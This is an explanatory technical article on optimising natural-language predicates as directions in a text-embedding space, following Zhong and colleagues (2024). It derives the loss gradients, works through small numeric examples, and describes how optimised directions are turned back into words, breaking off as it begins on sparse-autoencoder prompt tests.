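# Optimising natural-language predicates as directions in a text-embedding space

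## What is a natural-language predicate, and why can gradient descent not search for one?

A natural-language predicate is a description, such as "is about sports", that is true or false of a single text. A predicate splits a large collection of texts into those it fits and those it does not, and a statistical model can use the answers like any other yes/no variable. Such a model is attractive because its parameters are already in plain words, but good predicates are hard to find. Most of machine learning relies on gradient descent, which improves a list of numbers through many small adjustments. It cannot search for a phrase directly, because a phrase is not a list of numbers. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing the phrase with a direction in a space of text embeddings (the vectors that a neural network assigns to texts), optimising the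 direction, and having a language model put the result back into words.

### Why cluster centres and word lists are hard to read

Suppose a chatbot's operator has a million logged conversations and wants to know what people use the chatbot for and how that changed over the year. There are too many to read, so the usual approach is to fit a simple statistical model and look at its parameters.

One such model is k-means clustering, which groups texts whose embeddings lie close together. Each cluster has a centre, the average of its members' embeddings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses an OpenAI embedding model whose vectors have 1,536 entries, so a cluster centre in that space is a list of 1,536 unlabelled numbers. The analyst therefore reads a few members of the cluster and guesses what they have in common, though sometimes they share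 nothing that a person would recognise.

Topic models give the analyst words instead. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats a topic as a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and the analyst sees the most probable words. When Zhong and colleagues ran LDA on queries from WildChat, a public corpus of conversations with ChatGPT, one topic was "ar prompt description detailed". They had to go back to the texts to learn that these users wanted prompts for an image generator. Their own method produced the description "requesting graphic design prompts" for the same use. They also clustered the embeddings of a dataset of mathematics problems and extracted each cluster's most characteristic words. The first list began "asy, draw, axis, operatorname, tabular", which are terms from drawing and typesetting code. This procedure would be unlikely to produce the predicate "requires geometric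 reasoning", because geometry problems seldom contain the words "geometric" or "reasoning".

Those examples come from people presenting a rival method, but there is older and more neutral evidence. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) took the five most probable words of a topic, added a sixth that was improbable in that topic but common in another, and asked eight people to pick the intruder. In a list like dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow, everybody picks apple. When the topic has no evident theme, people pick more or less at random. Of the three models in the study, the correlated topic model generally predicted unseen documents best, yet people spotted the intruder least reliably in its topics. The test is still used often, though mostly on general corpora, according to *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026).

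Even a coherent word list can be ambiguous. Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, discuss two topics from a survey on immigration that share five of their top ten words, including "deport" and "illeg". The survey's researchers labelled one topic as a little jail time followed by deportation and the other as "No prison, deportation", even though the second topic's list contains "prison", "serv", "time" and "sentence". Unlike a bag of words, a predicate can express negation.

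### Predicates, denotations and embeddings

A predicate is a string. Statistical work uses its denotation, written ⟦φ⟧ for a predicate φ, which is the function that returns 1 for each text the predicate is true of and 0 for the others. If φ is "is sports-related", then ⟦φ⟧("I love soccer.") = 1. Whether a predicate is true of a text depends on what they mean, not on whether they share words. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "mentions about family", which is true of "My daughter loves me" and false of "I'm going to school".

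In an introductory post on the 2024 paper, its first author, Ruiqi Zhong, defines the denotation as the answer, 1 or 0, that a person gives after looking at the predicate and the sample. In practice a language model answers instead, and it can be wrong. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024), which describes texts through a model's answers to yes/no questions, lists this as one of its two major limitations, along with the amount of computation it needs.

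Several predicates together turn a text into a row of ones and zeros that anyone can read. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "A study shows that exercise is good for health." A model should return [1, 0, 1] when asked whether this sentence is about health, whether it is about politics and whether it describes research.

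An ordinary text embedding is also a vector, but a neural network has learned its entries, and they have no labels. Texts on similar topics, such as "I love soccer." and a match report, should get vectors that point in similar directions. The dot product measures this similarity by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, so the dot product of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6. Zhong and colleagues scale their embeddings to length 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions.

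### A probability distribution built from predicates

To fit a statistical model, one needs a formula that connects the predicates to the data. Zhong and colleagues attach a real-valued weight to each predicate and define what they call a predicate-conditioned distribution. With φ now standing for a list of predicates and w for the list of their weights, the probability of a text x is

p(x) = exp(w · ⟦φ⟧(x)) / Σ exp(w · ⟦φ⟧(x′)),

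where the sum runs over every text x′ in the corpus. The distribution cannot produce new text. It only spreads probability over the texts already in hand, with more going to those that satisfy predicates with positive weights and less to those that satisfy predicates with negative ones.

The paper's example uses the predicates "is in English", with weight −5, and "is sports-related", with weight 3. An English text that is not sports-related scores −5 · 1 + 3 · 0 = −5. A small table can show the whole calculation for a corpus of four texts, one for each combination of the two predicates.

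| Text | ⟦φ⟧(x) | w · ⟦φ⟧(x) | exp | p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, not sports | [1, 0] | −5 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |
| English, sports | [1, 1] | −2 | 0.135 | 0.006 |
| Not English, not sports | [0, 0] | 0 | 1 | 0.047 |
| Not English, sports | [0, 1] | 3 | 20.09 | 0.946 |

Nearly all the probability lands on the sports text in another language.

The formula is useful only when the weights vary, because with one fixed set of weights for the whole corpus, the best fit would be weights of zero and equal probability for every text. In the time-series model, each moment has its own weights, which drift gradually, and a rising weight on "contains a medical concept" from 2020 onwards would be a trend that the predicate describes. In the clustering model, each text has a large weight on one predicate and zero on the rest, which assigns it to that predicate's cluster. A third model, for classification,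 uses the ones and zeros as inputs to an ordinary logistic regression instead of using the distribution.

Fitting any of these means making a loss small, where the loss is a single number that measures how badly the parameters account for the data. For the distribution above, it is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the text that occurred. The loss is 0.055 if that text is the non-English sports one, and 8.055 if it is the English text about something else. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. In the first case, raising the sports weight from 3 to 3.1 lowers the loss from 0.055 to 0.051, so the slope is negative. Gradient descent therefore raises the weight a little, recomputes the slopes and repeats.

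### Two obstacles

Gradient descent can optimise the weights but not the predicates, because text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. No phrase lies a tenth of the way from "is sports-related" to "is about politics". The smallest edit to a string is one character, and deleting one letter turns "is sports-related" into "is ports-related", a predicate about harbours. The loss therefore jumps between values as the predicate changes, so it has no gradient with respect to the predicate.

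Gradients can still help in a search over words. AutoPrompt, which looks for a prompt that makes a language model do a task well, takes the gradient with respect to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt, uses it to choose a replacement, and then checks whether the swap helped. The resulting prompts can be effective, but they are hard to read. *iPrompt* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2022) compared AutoPrompt with its own method on small arithmetic datasets, where a correct explanation had to contain a keyword such as "add" or "sum". AutoPrompt's top answer passed 13 per cent of the time and iPrompt's passed 60 per cent. Other methods optimise the prompt as vectors that need not correspond to words, so the result can do the task but is useless as an explanation.

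The second obstacle is that scoring a predicate takes many calls to a language model. The sum in the formula runs over the whole corpus, so each new predicate needs a denotation for every text, and each denotation takes one call. When Zhong and colleagues clustered 1,024 WildChat dialogues, they tried about 100 predicates, which took roughly 100,000 calls. All their open-ended applications together used at most $50 of credit, but the provider's rate limits made the work slow. They could have run a small model on their own hardware, as they did for their benchmarks, but for the more elaborate predicates they chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the cheapest model they felt confident in.

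At larger scale, cost also matters. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) estimates that answering 10,000 yes/no questions about 8.8 million articles would cost $244,551. This assumes an inexpensive model, GPT-4o-mini, and twenty questions per prompt, which still requires about 4.4 billion passes through the model. The paper instead uses a trained classifier, which answers all the questions for a few tens of dollars. Oda and colleagues similarly have a language model answer each question for 100 texts, then fit a small regression on the texts' embeddings to predict the answers for the rest. This suits a fixed list of questions, but a search keeps generating new ones, each of which would need another 100 answers from the language model, and its results would be subject to the regression's errors.

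The search would be manageable if testing a guess took almost no computation, or if a gradient kept the number of guesses small. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word strings, nearly all of them nonsense, and the loss doesn't indicate which ones to try. Singh and colleagues call exact search over fluent strings intractable.

### Proposing and testing

Researchers therefore used a language model to propose predicates. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 five texts from each of two collections and asked it to complete a sentence about how the second differed from the first. Repeating this with different samples gave 60 candidates, and a second model tested each one on 400 random pairs of texts. These candidates were comparisons, true when one text was, for example, "more positive" than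 another. Predicates that are true or false of a single text came in the 2023 paper. On 54 classification tasks with human-written descriptions, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 came close to the human description in 4 tasks on its own and in 17 with the testing step. Fine-tuning raised that to 33, and a larger fine-tuned model reached 41.

The 2023 system told the proposer what the user wanted to find out, and kept only candidates that were true significantly more often in one collection than in the other. On 300 synthetic problems with known answers, GPT-4 with a stated goal was right 8 per cent of the time when the system picked one of its proposals at random, and 27 per cent when it picked the one that tested best. Newer models would presumably propose better candidates, but in both papers the first guess is usually poor, and checking candidates against many texts helps a lot.

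The proposer only ever works from a sample of the corpus. GPT-3's context window limited the 2022 system to ten texts at a time. Windows have grown since, but Movva and colleagues still named context length and weak reasoning over many examples as hurdles in 2025. The 2022 system partly compensated by training a classifier to tell the two collections apart and drawing some of its prompts from the texts classified with the most confidence. iPrompt feeds results back into the search. It ranks the candidates, cuts the best ones off at a random point and has the model write new endings, so "Combine the numbers" might become "Combine both arguments". This keeps the search near phrases that have already worked, but the new endings are still guesses, and a low score doesn't show which other phrase would have scored higher.

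## How does a direction replace a predicate, and how is the loss differentiated?

A gradient would show which way to move, but the denotation, the only part of the formula for p(x) that isn't smooth, prevents us from computing one. Zhong and colleagues replace the denotation with a function of ordinary numbers and keep the rest of the formula.

### A dot product in place of the denotation

Let e(x) be the embedding of a text x, scaled to length 1, and let u be a unit vector of the same dimension. The method replaces ⟦φ⟧(x) in the loss with the dot product u · e(x). The vector u is the relaxed predicate, and a model with K predicates has K such vectors. Rotating any of them slightly changes the loss by a correspondingly small amount.

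Zhong and colleagues hope that if the best predicate is "is sports-related", the embedding space will have a direction that encodes the sports topic, the optimisation will find it, and sports texts will have high dot products with it. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that a given predicate has such a direction.

Replacing the predicate with a direction also takes the language model out of the inner loop. Scoring a new predicate on 2,048 texts takes 2,048 calls to a language model. To score directions, a neural network embeds each text once, at the start. If the embeddings have 1,000 entries, scoring each new direction on all the texts then takes about two million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a tiny fraction of a second.

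This is an unusual kind of relaxation. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) surveys ways of training models that make an intermediate discrete choice, where the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined elsewhere. Some methods keep the choice and substitute another gradient for it, and others estimate the gradient by sampling. A continuous relaxation usually replaces the choice with a weighted average of all the options. For predicates, that might mean 0.7 times the denotation of "is about sports" plus 0.3 times that of "is about politics". This would require listing the candidate phrases and computing the denotation of each one on every text. The dot product needs no such list, but it lacks a useful property of the average, where putting all the weight on one option recovers that option exactly. No direction belongs to any particular phrase,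 so getting back to words takes a separate step.

Zhong and colleagues tested how much the embedding space contributes by rerunning their benchmarks with one-hot embeddings. A one-hot embedding has a 1 in a position reserved for that text and 0 everywhere else, so any two texts are at right angles and the embeddings don't show which texts are alike. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a learned predicate picks out the same texts as the correct one. The average fell from 0.64 to 0.50 in clustering and from 0.64 to 0.58 in time-series problems, but only from 0.73 to 0.72 in classification.

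The paper calls informative embeddings crucial, which seems right for clustering but too strong for classification. The likely reason is that a direction in one-hot space amounts to a separate score for each text. In classification, the labels are enough to set these scores, but clustering has no labels, so any information about which texts are similar has to come from the embeddings. Even in clustering, one-hot vectors did as well as real embeddings on AG News, a dataset with only four broad topics.

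### Why the direction has length 1

The exponent contains the product w(u · e(x)), which stays the same if u becomes ten times longer and w ten times smaller. If u could have any length, gradient descent could lower the loss by lengthening u instead of turning it towards a better concept. Fixing u's length at 1 means that only its direction can change, and w alone determines how strongly that direction affects the exponent.

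The weight therefore has to compensate for a difference in scale. A predicate with weight 3 gives the texts it fits a score 3 higher than the rest. Suppose sports texts have a dot product of about 0.8 with u and other texts about 0.3. The gap is about 0.5, so w must be about 6 to produce the same difference in score.

It doesn't matter that the other texts are at 0.3 instead of 0. Adding the same amount to every text's score multiplies the top and the bottom of the formula by the same factor, which cancels. (This is not quite true of the classification model, where each class has its own weight and the extra 0.3 works like an intercept.)

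All texts that satisfy a predicate get the same value, 1, so they stay equally probable however large the weight is. With a direction, the dot product varies from text to text, and a larger weight magnifies the differences. A text with a dot product of 0.9 is 2.7 times as probable as a text at 0.8 when the weight is 10, and about 22,000 times as probable when the weight is 100.

### The clustering loss

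In the clustering model, wₓ is the list of weights for text x, and τ is the one large weight in it, on the predicate of the text's own cluster. The loss adds up the negative log-probabilities of all the texts in the corpus:

L = −Σ log p(x | φ, wₓ).

Zhong and colleagues give 10 as an example of a large τ and then define the loss by letting τ go to infinity. In that limit, a predicate that is true of n texts gives each of them a probability of 1/n and every other text a probability of zero. Texts that fit no predicate would make the loss infinite, so the model includes a background cluster that spreads its probability evenly over the whole corpus. The loss on any one text is then at most the logarithm of the corpus size.

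A predicate lowers this loss most when it is true of many texts but not all of them. In a corpus of 2,048 texts, each text in the background cluster contributes log 2,048 = 7.62 to the loss. If a predicate is true of 200 texts, each of them contributes log 200 = 5.30 instead, which lowers the loss by 2.33 per text and 465 in total. A predicate that is true of 1,000 texts lowers it by only 0.72 per text but by 717 in total, and a predicate that is true of every text does not lower it at all.

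The limiting loss depends only on how many texts each predicate covers and how the predicates overlap, so it does not reward coherent topics. The predicate "has an even number of characters" would be true of about half the corpus and would lower the loss by about 710, more than a predicate covering a coherent cluster of 200 sports texts. Coherence has to come from the embedding space, where neighbouring texts tend to have similar content, and from the language model that later puts the direction into words.

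For directions, τ has to stay finite, because if it went to infinity, all the probability would go to the single text with the highest dot product.

### The time-series loss

In the time-series model, one text xₜ arrives at each moment t, and wₜ is the list of weights at that moment.

With a separate set of weights for every text, the model could explain each one by choosing weights to suit it, and the "trend" would be noise. Zhong and colleagues prevent this by assuming that the weights follow a random walk, in which each wₜ equals the previous one plus normally distributed noise of variance 1/λ. The negative logarithm of a normal density is a squared distance plus a constant, so the assumption appears in the loss as a penalty on jumps:

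L = −Σ log p(xₜ | φ, wₜ) + (λ/2) Σ ‖wₜ − wₜ₊₁‖².

If λ is 10, a weight that jumps from 0 to 3 in one step incurs a penalty of 5 × 9 = 45. Reaching 3 in thirty steps of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 30 × 5 × 0.01 = 1.5. Spreading a change evenly over n steps divides the penalty by n, so the model fits gradual trends unless the texts give strong evidence of a sudden change. The penalty doesn't involve the predicates, so its derivative with respect to a direction is zero.

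### The classification loss

In the classification model, each text comes with a label y, such as "fake news" or "other news", and the model predicts the label from the predicates. It has a table of weights W with one row for each class and one column for each predicate. The score of class c is

s_c = Σ W_ck ⟦φ_k⟧(x), summed over the predicates k,

and the model converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total, q_c = exp(s_c) / Σ exp(s_c′). This conversion is called the softmax, and the formula for p(x) is a softmax as well, with texts in place of classes. The loss is the sum of −log q_y over all the labelled texts, as in any logistic regression.

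### The gradient for a distribution over texts

Zhong and colleagues state that these losses become differentiable once the dot product replaces the denotation. They do not give the gradient, but it takes a few lines to derive and shows how the optimisation changes a direction.

Take one direction u with a fixed weight w, and a group of texts that it should explain, such as the members of one cluster. Write ē for the mean embedding of the group. The average of −log p(x) over the group is

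L(u) = log Σ exp(w u · e(x′)) − w u · ē,

where the sum runs over every text x′ in the corpus. The gradient of the last term with respect to u is −w ē, because the term is linear in u.

For the other term, the gradient of the logarithm of a sum is the gradient of the sum divided by the sum. Each exponential contributes itself times w e(x′). Dividing by the total turns the exponentials into the probabilities p(x′), so the result is w times a probability-weighted average of all the embeddings. Call that average m. It is the embedding that the model would expect if it drew a text at random from its current distribution. Together,

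∇L = w (m − ē).

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so when the weight is positive, it moves u towards the texts that u should explain and away from the texts to which the model currently assigns high probability. If the two averages are equal, the gradient is zero.

Subtracting m makes the direction specific to the cluster. Suppose a corpus consists of English news articles and the cluster to explain is the sports articles. The embeddings of the sports articles share a component with the rest of the corpus because all the texts are English news. That component is in both ē and m, so it largely cancels, leaving the part that distinguishes sports from the rest.

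With several directions, the gradient for direction k is w_k (m − ē), where m is computed from the full distribution, which includes all the directions. If another direction already accounts for the politics texts, m reflects that, and direction k doesn't move towards politics too.

In the time-series model, each moment contributes a term, so the gradient is Σ wₜ (mₜ − e(xₜ)). Descent moves u towards the text that arrived at moment t if wₜ is positive, and away from it if wₜ is negative. If the weights are small, every mₜ is close to the average embedding of the corpus. The sum is then approximately a covariance, and u moves towards whatever feature of the embeddings rises and falls with the weights.

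### The gradient for classification

The chain rule gives the classification gradient by multiplying the slopes of successive steps. A change in the direction u_k changes the dot product u_k · e(x), which changes the class scores and therefore the loss.

Start from the loss. For one text with label y, the slope of −log q_y with respect to the score of class c is q_c − 1 if c is the correct class and q_c otherwise. This is the model's error on that class, and it is negative when the correct class has too little probability. The slope of the score s_c with respect to the dot product is the weight W_ck. The gradient of the dot product with respect to u_k is e(x). Multiplying the three and adding over the classes gives

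∇L = (Σ W_ck × error_c) e(x).

The gradient for the whole dataset is the sum of these over all the texts.

One application in the paper compares two language models, Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus, by predicting from a user's query which model's answer people preferred. Suppose a direction u has weight 1 for "preferred Claude" and −1 for "preferred Llama", and the current model gives Claude a probability of 0.3 for a query where people preferred Claude. The errors are −0.7 for Claude and 0.7 for Llama. The factor in front of the query's embedding is 1 × (−0.7) + (−1) × 0.7 = −1.4, so descent moves u towards that embedding in proportion to 1.4. If the model had already given Claude 0.95, the factor would be −0.1 and the query would barely move u.

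Badly predicted texts therefore dominate the update. The formula also has no m; the comparison comes from texts in the other classes, which move the direction the opposite way.

### Staying on the sphere

All vectors of length 1 form the surface of a sphere, and a plain gradient step leaves it. The usual remedy has two parts. One removes from the gradient g the component that points along u, since this could only lengthen or shorten u:

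g − (g · u) u.

The remainder is the projected gradient, which is tangent to the sphere at u. A step in the opposite direction makes the vector slightly longer than 1, and dividing it by its length returns it to the sphere.

Other relaxations use similar corrections. Wu describes SPIGOT, a method for training models that choose a grammatical structure. SPIGOT takes a gradient step and, if the result is outside the region of permitted values, projects it back.

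The paper does not specify how Zhong and colleagues keep their directions at length 1, or which optimiser they use. For plain gradient descent, skipping the projection and only dividing by the length afterwards changes how far the direction moves along the sphere, but not which way it sets off. If the step size is η, the new direction is u − ηg divided by its length. Splitting g into its components along and perpendicular to u shows that a projected step of size η / (1 − η g · u) would reach exactly the same direction, as long as the denominator is positive.

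A programmer can also write u / ‖u‖ into the loss and let the software differentiate it, which gives the projected gradient when u has length 1. However, many popular optimisers rescale each coordinate separately, so they would turn u in a somewhat different direction than the projected gradient would.

### Four texts by hand

A made-up corpus of four texts with two-dimensional embeddings is small enough to work through by hand. The football report and the footballer's trial form the cluster to explain. The weight is 2, and the direction starts at the court ruling's embedding, u = (0, 1).

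| Text | Embedding | u · e(x) | exp(2 u · e(x)) | p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football report | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Footballer's trial | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.20 |
| Court ruling | (0, 1) | 1 | 7.39 | 0.44 |
| Election | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.30 |

The starting point is poor because the two texts in the cluster together have only 26 per cent of the probability. The loss, which is the average of their negative log-probabilities, is 2.21.

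The mean embedding of the cluster is ē = (0.9, 0.3). Averaging all four embeddings with the probabilities in the table gives m = (0.04, 0.80). The gradient is therefore

2 × (0.04 − 0.9, 0.80 − 0.3) = (−1.72, 1.00).

Since u points straight up, the projection removes the second entry and leaves (−1.72, 0). Moving in the opposite direction with step size 0.5 gives (0.86, 1), and dividing by its length, 1.32, gives (0.65, 0.76). The loss at this new direction is 1.20, and the two sports texts now have 64 per cent of the probability.

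Without the projection, the same step would have led to (0.86, 0.50) and a loss of 0.94, the same result as a projected step of size 1.00. The longer move happened to help in this case. With projected steps of 0.5, the search continues as follows.

| Projected steps taken | Direction | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 2.21 |
| 1 | (0.65, 0.76) | 1.20 |
| 2 | (0.92, 0.39) | 0.89 |
| 3 | (0.98, 0.21) | 0.83 |
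| Optimum | (1.00, −0.03) | 0.81 |

The optimum is close to (1, 0), the embedding of the football report, but tilted about 1.5 degrees away from the court ruling. The average direction of the cluster, (0.95, 0.32), has a higher loss of 0.86 because it gives more probability to the court ruling. The term m in the gradient accounts for the difference between the two directions.

A real predicate that was true of exactly the first two texts would have a loss of 0.82 at the same weight, slightly higher than the best direction's. The direction's loss is lower because its dot product with the election text is −0.6, while a denotation can't go below 0. Relaxed losses and real losses are therefore not directly comparable, and a low relaxed loss doesn't guarantee that an equally good predicate exists.

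The best direction also depends on the weight. At a weight of 10, the direction (1, 0) has a loss of 1.13, because the weight magnifies the gap between the football report at 1 and the trial at 0.8. The best direction is then about (0.95, 0.32), where both texts have a dot product of 0.95. Its loss is 0.694, almost exactly the log 2 that a perfect predicate with an unlimited weight would have.

### Alternating between weights and directions

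The example held the weight fixed, but the method has to find both the weights and the directions. Zhong and colleagues alternate between them. They use the embeddings of K randomly chosen texts as the first K directions. They then find the best weights for those directions, find the best directions for those weights, and repeat both steps ten times.

The step that finds the weights is the only part a user has to write separately for each model. In clustering, it assigns each text to the cluster that gives it the highest probability. In classification, it is a standard logistic regression. In the time-series model, the loss is convex in the weights, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a minimum that is only local.

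When clustering, the method doesn't run gradient descent on everything at once, because assigning a text to a cluster is a discrete choice and has no gradient. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) notes that hidden choices like this can usually be handled by enumeration, as long as there aren't too many values. Each text can be assigned only to one of the K clusters or the background, so trying every option takes little compute, but there is no comparable list of predicates to try.

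The procedure resembles k-means, which also alternates between assigning texts to centres and moving the centres. Because the gradient contains m as well as ē, each direction moves to where it best separates its cluster from the rest of the corpus. With ē alone, each direction would move to the average direction of its cluster, and the procedure would be a version of k-means on the sphere.

If both steps find a true minimum, the loss never rises from one round to the next, but it may not reach the lowest possible value. For fixed weights, the loss would be convex in u if u could have any length, but u is restricted to a sphere, which is not a convex set. Choosing the weights and directions jointly adds further local minima. Different starting texts can therefore lead to different results. Zhong and colleagues averaged their benchmark results over five random seeds to reduce this noise.

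The weights can also grow without limit. In the four-text example, if the direction stayed at (1, 0) and the weight were free, the best weight would be 3.17, with a loss of 0.77. The direction would then turn towards (0.95, 0.32) to bring the scores of the two sports texts closer together, and a larger weight would lower the loss further. As these two steps repeated, the loss would approach log 2 without reaching it. Logistic regression has the same problem whenever its features separate the classes perfectly. The clustering model avoids it by fixing the weight at τ. In the time-series model, the penalty restrains a weight that changes over time.

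The same method can optimise a single direction while the other predicates stay in words. Zhong and colleagues do this during refinement, when they replace one predicate at a time. With two predicates, the score of a text is then w₁ ⟦φ₁⟧(x) + w₂ (u · e(x)), where φ₁ is a phrase with denotations from a language model and u is the direction being optimised. The denotations of φ₁ don't change as u moves, so the language model has to compute them only once. The gradient is still w₂ (m − ē), but m now comes from the mixed distribution, so u moves towards what φ₁ leaves unexplained.

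## How is the optimised direction turned back into words?

Optimisation produces a direction, a list of numbers no easier to read than a cluster centre. To get a predicate from it, Zhong and colleagues show a language model some of the texts, ordered by the direction, ask for descriptions that would explain the order, and keep the ones that match it best. They call this step discretisation.

### Proposing candidates and ranking them

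The procedure first draws random texts from the corpus and sorts them by their dot product with the direction, lowest first. A language model then receives a prompt containing the sorted texts and their scores, and has to suggest predicates that are more often true of texts near the end of the list. In the benchmarks, this model was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Some candidate predicates will be poor, because the model is given only a sample of the texts and may propose a predicate that fits them by coincidence. A second model, the much smaller Flan-T5 XL in the benchmarks, therefore computes each candidate's denotation, which is a one or a zero for every text. The algorithm then calculates the Pearson correlation between these values and the texts' dot products with the direction, and keeps the five candidates with the highest correlations.

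Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. When one of the lists contains only ones and zeros, it simplifies to

r = (a₁ − a₀) √(p(1 − p)) / σ,

where a₁ is the average dot product of the texts that satisfy the predicate, a₀ is the average for the rest, p is the share of texts that satisfy it, and σ is the standard deviation of all the dot products.

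In the four-text corpus, the best direction at a weight of 2 was close to (1, 0). The texts' dot products with (1, 0) are 1, 0.8, 0 and −0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.64. "Is about sports" is true of the first two texts, whose dot products average 0.9, and false of the other two, whose dot products average −0.3. The correlation between the predicate and the dot products is therefore 1.2 × 0.5 / 0.64 = 0.94. The table includes other candidates that a language model might suggest.

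| Candidate | Football report (1) | Footballer's trial (0.8) | Court ruling (0) | Election (−0.6) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is about sports" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| "is about sports or the law" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| "reports on a match" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| "mentions a court" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| "is about politics" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.81 |

No predicate could score above 0.94 here, since a yes/no answer can't reproduce the difference between 1 and 0.8.

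A score should rank the right predicate above those that are too broad or too narrow, but many common scores don't. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 scores for descriptions of neurons, or of anything else that assigns a number to each input. They started from the correct labels for a concept, deleted half of them at random or added wrong ones, and checked whether the score fell. Only five scores, including Pearson correlation, passed both tests.

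The plain difference a₁ − a₀ was one of the measures that failed, and the formula shows why. Suppose a concept is true of a tenth of the texts and we relabel half of those texts as negative. The difference shrinks by only about 5 per cent, because the mislabelled texts are a small share of the negatives. The correlation shrinks by about 31 per cent, mostly because p has halved. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that scoring descriptions only on top-scoring and random texts, a common shortcut, fails the tests. Zhong and colleagues avoid this shortcut by computing the correlation on texts drawn evenly from the corpus.

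The clustering model ranks candidates by the signed correlation because a cluster's weight can't be negative, so "is about politics" comes last. The classification and time-series models rank them by the absolute value because a predicate's weight can be negative. In those models, "is about politics" ties for second place, since a negative weight on it would favour texts about sports over texts about the election.

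### The full algorithm

In the first stage, the algorithm optimises all K directions together, alternating between weights and directions. It then discretises each direction by choosing the candidate predicate with the highest correlation, without checking how that choice affects the loss.

The second stage is refinement, which replaces one predicate at a time. Each step goes as follows.

1. Set each predicate's denotation to zero in turn, refit the weights, and see how far the loss rises. The predicate whose removal raises it least is the least useful.
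2. Put a new direction in that predicate's place, starting from the embedding of another random text. Alternate ten times between fitting the weights and optimising this one direction, while the other predicates stay in words.
3. Discretise the direction into five candidates.
4. Compute the loss with each candidate and with the old predicate, refitting the weights every time (a predicate usually needs a smaller weight than a direction), and keep whichever gives the lowest loss.

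The first step tends to pick out duplicates. Suppose that in a corpus of 2,048 texts, "is about sports" is true of 200, "mentions a team" is true of 220, and both are true of 190. Removing "is about sports" raises the clustering loss by only 41, because "mentions a team" still covers those 190 texts. Without the overlap, removing it would raise the loss by 465. Duplicates can still remain if there are few steps. Zhong and colleagues used five steps to sort WildChat queries into six clusters, and their results included one cluster for screenplay writing and another for help with writing or editing text in general.

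Refinement starts the new direction from a random text, whereas iPrompt edits the old wording. The old predicate is used only in the final comparison, where it is included alongside the new candidates so that a step can't make the loss worse, provided the weights are fitted properly. If no candidate beats it, it remains the least useful predicate, and the next step tries to replace it again from a different starting text.

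In the benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues ran ten refinement steps, which improved the results on every dataset. Ten steps can replace at most ten predicates. The clustering dataset Bills has 21 topics, so with one predicate per topic, at least eleven would keep their initial wording. More steps might help there, but they would require more calls to a language model. The WildChat run involved eleven discretisations, six at the start and five during refinement, and tried about 100 predicates in total. Each discretisation therefore tested roughly nine candidates on 1,024 dialogues, which took about 9,000 calls. Finding the least useful predicate takes no further calls, because the denotations already exist.

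### Why the loss cannot choose the words alone

Ranking candidates by correlation first is useful even though the final choice depends on the loss, because different predicates can have the same loss. In the four-text corpus, "is about sports" and "mentions a court" are each true of two texts, so taken alone they give exactly the same clustering loss, but their correlations with the optimised direction differ.

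The algorithm picks the candidate with the lowest loss from the final five. Broad predicates tend to reduce the loss more, which may partly explain a result on DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopaedia entries. The benchmark had separate predicates for plants and animals, each true of 7 per cent of the 2,048 texts, but the algorithm learned "a specific species of plant or animal", which was true of 14 per cent. On its own, a predicate true of 14 per cent of the texts lowers the clustering loss by about 564, compared with 381 for one true of 7 per cent.

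### Steering the result through the prompt

An analyst who cares about only one aspect of the texts can state that goal in the discretisation prompt. When Zhong and colleagues clustered the MATH dataset of mathematics problems, they told GPT-4o that they wanted clusters "based on the type of skills required to solve them". The five resulting predicates were about algebraic manipulation, probability or combinatorics, geometric reasoning, number theory, and calculus or limits.

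The dataset's five subareas are algebra, counting and probability, geometry, number theory and precalculus, and the paper counts all five as recovered. The precalculus match is loose, since students learn precalculus before calculus. There is also no unsteered run for comparison, so it is hard to know how much the instruction contributed.

The prompt for the WildChat queries was much longer. It explained that the user built chatbots and wanted to know only about applications. "Refers to pop culture" would therefore not count, but wanting information about a pop-culture figure would. Each predicate had to begin with "the user wants to" and come with an explanation and an example. The prompt ruled out subjective descriptions such as "is surprising" and comparisons such as "uses more polite language".

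These instructions affect the wording but not the direction. The optimisation has already finished when the language model is given the goal, and the embeddings may have grouped the texts by something unrelated to it. If a direction separates long problems from short ones, a model told to name a skill will still name one. The correlation would be low, but the initialisation sets no minimum correlation and uses the best candidate available. Refinement could replace that predicate later, although the loss doesn't include the analyst's goal either.

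### Tests of the prompt

Movva and colleagues tested several versions of the prompt for their own method, which uses a sparse autoencoder. This network learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each text's embedding from a few of them. Each neuron corresponds to one direction and is active only for texts whose embeddings are rebuilt using that direction.

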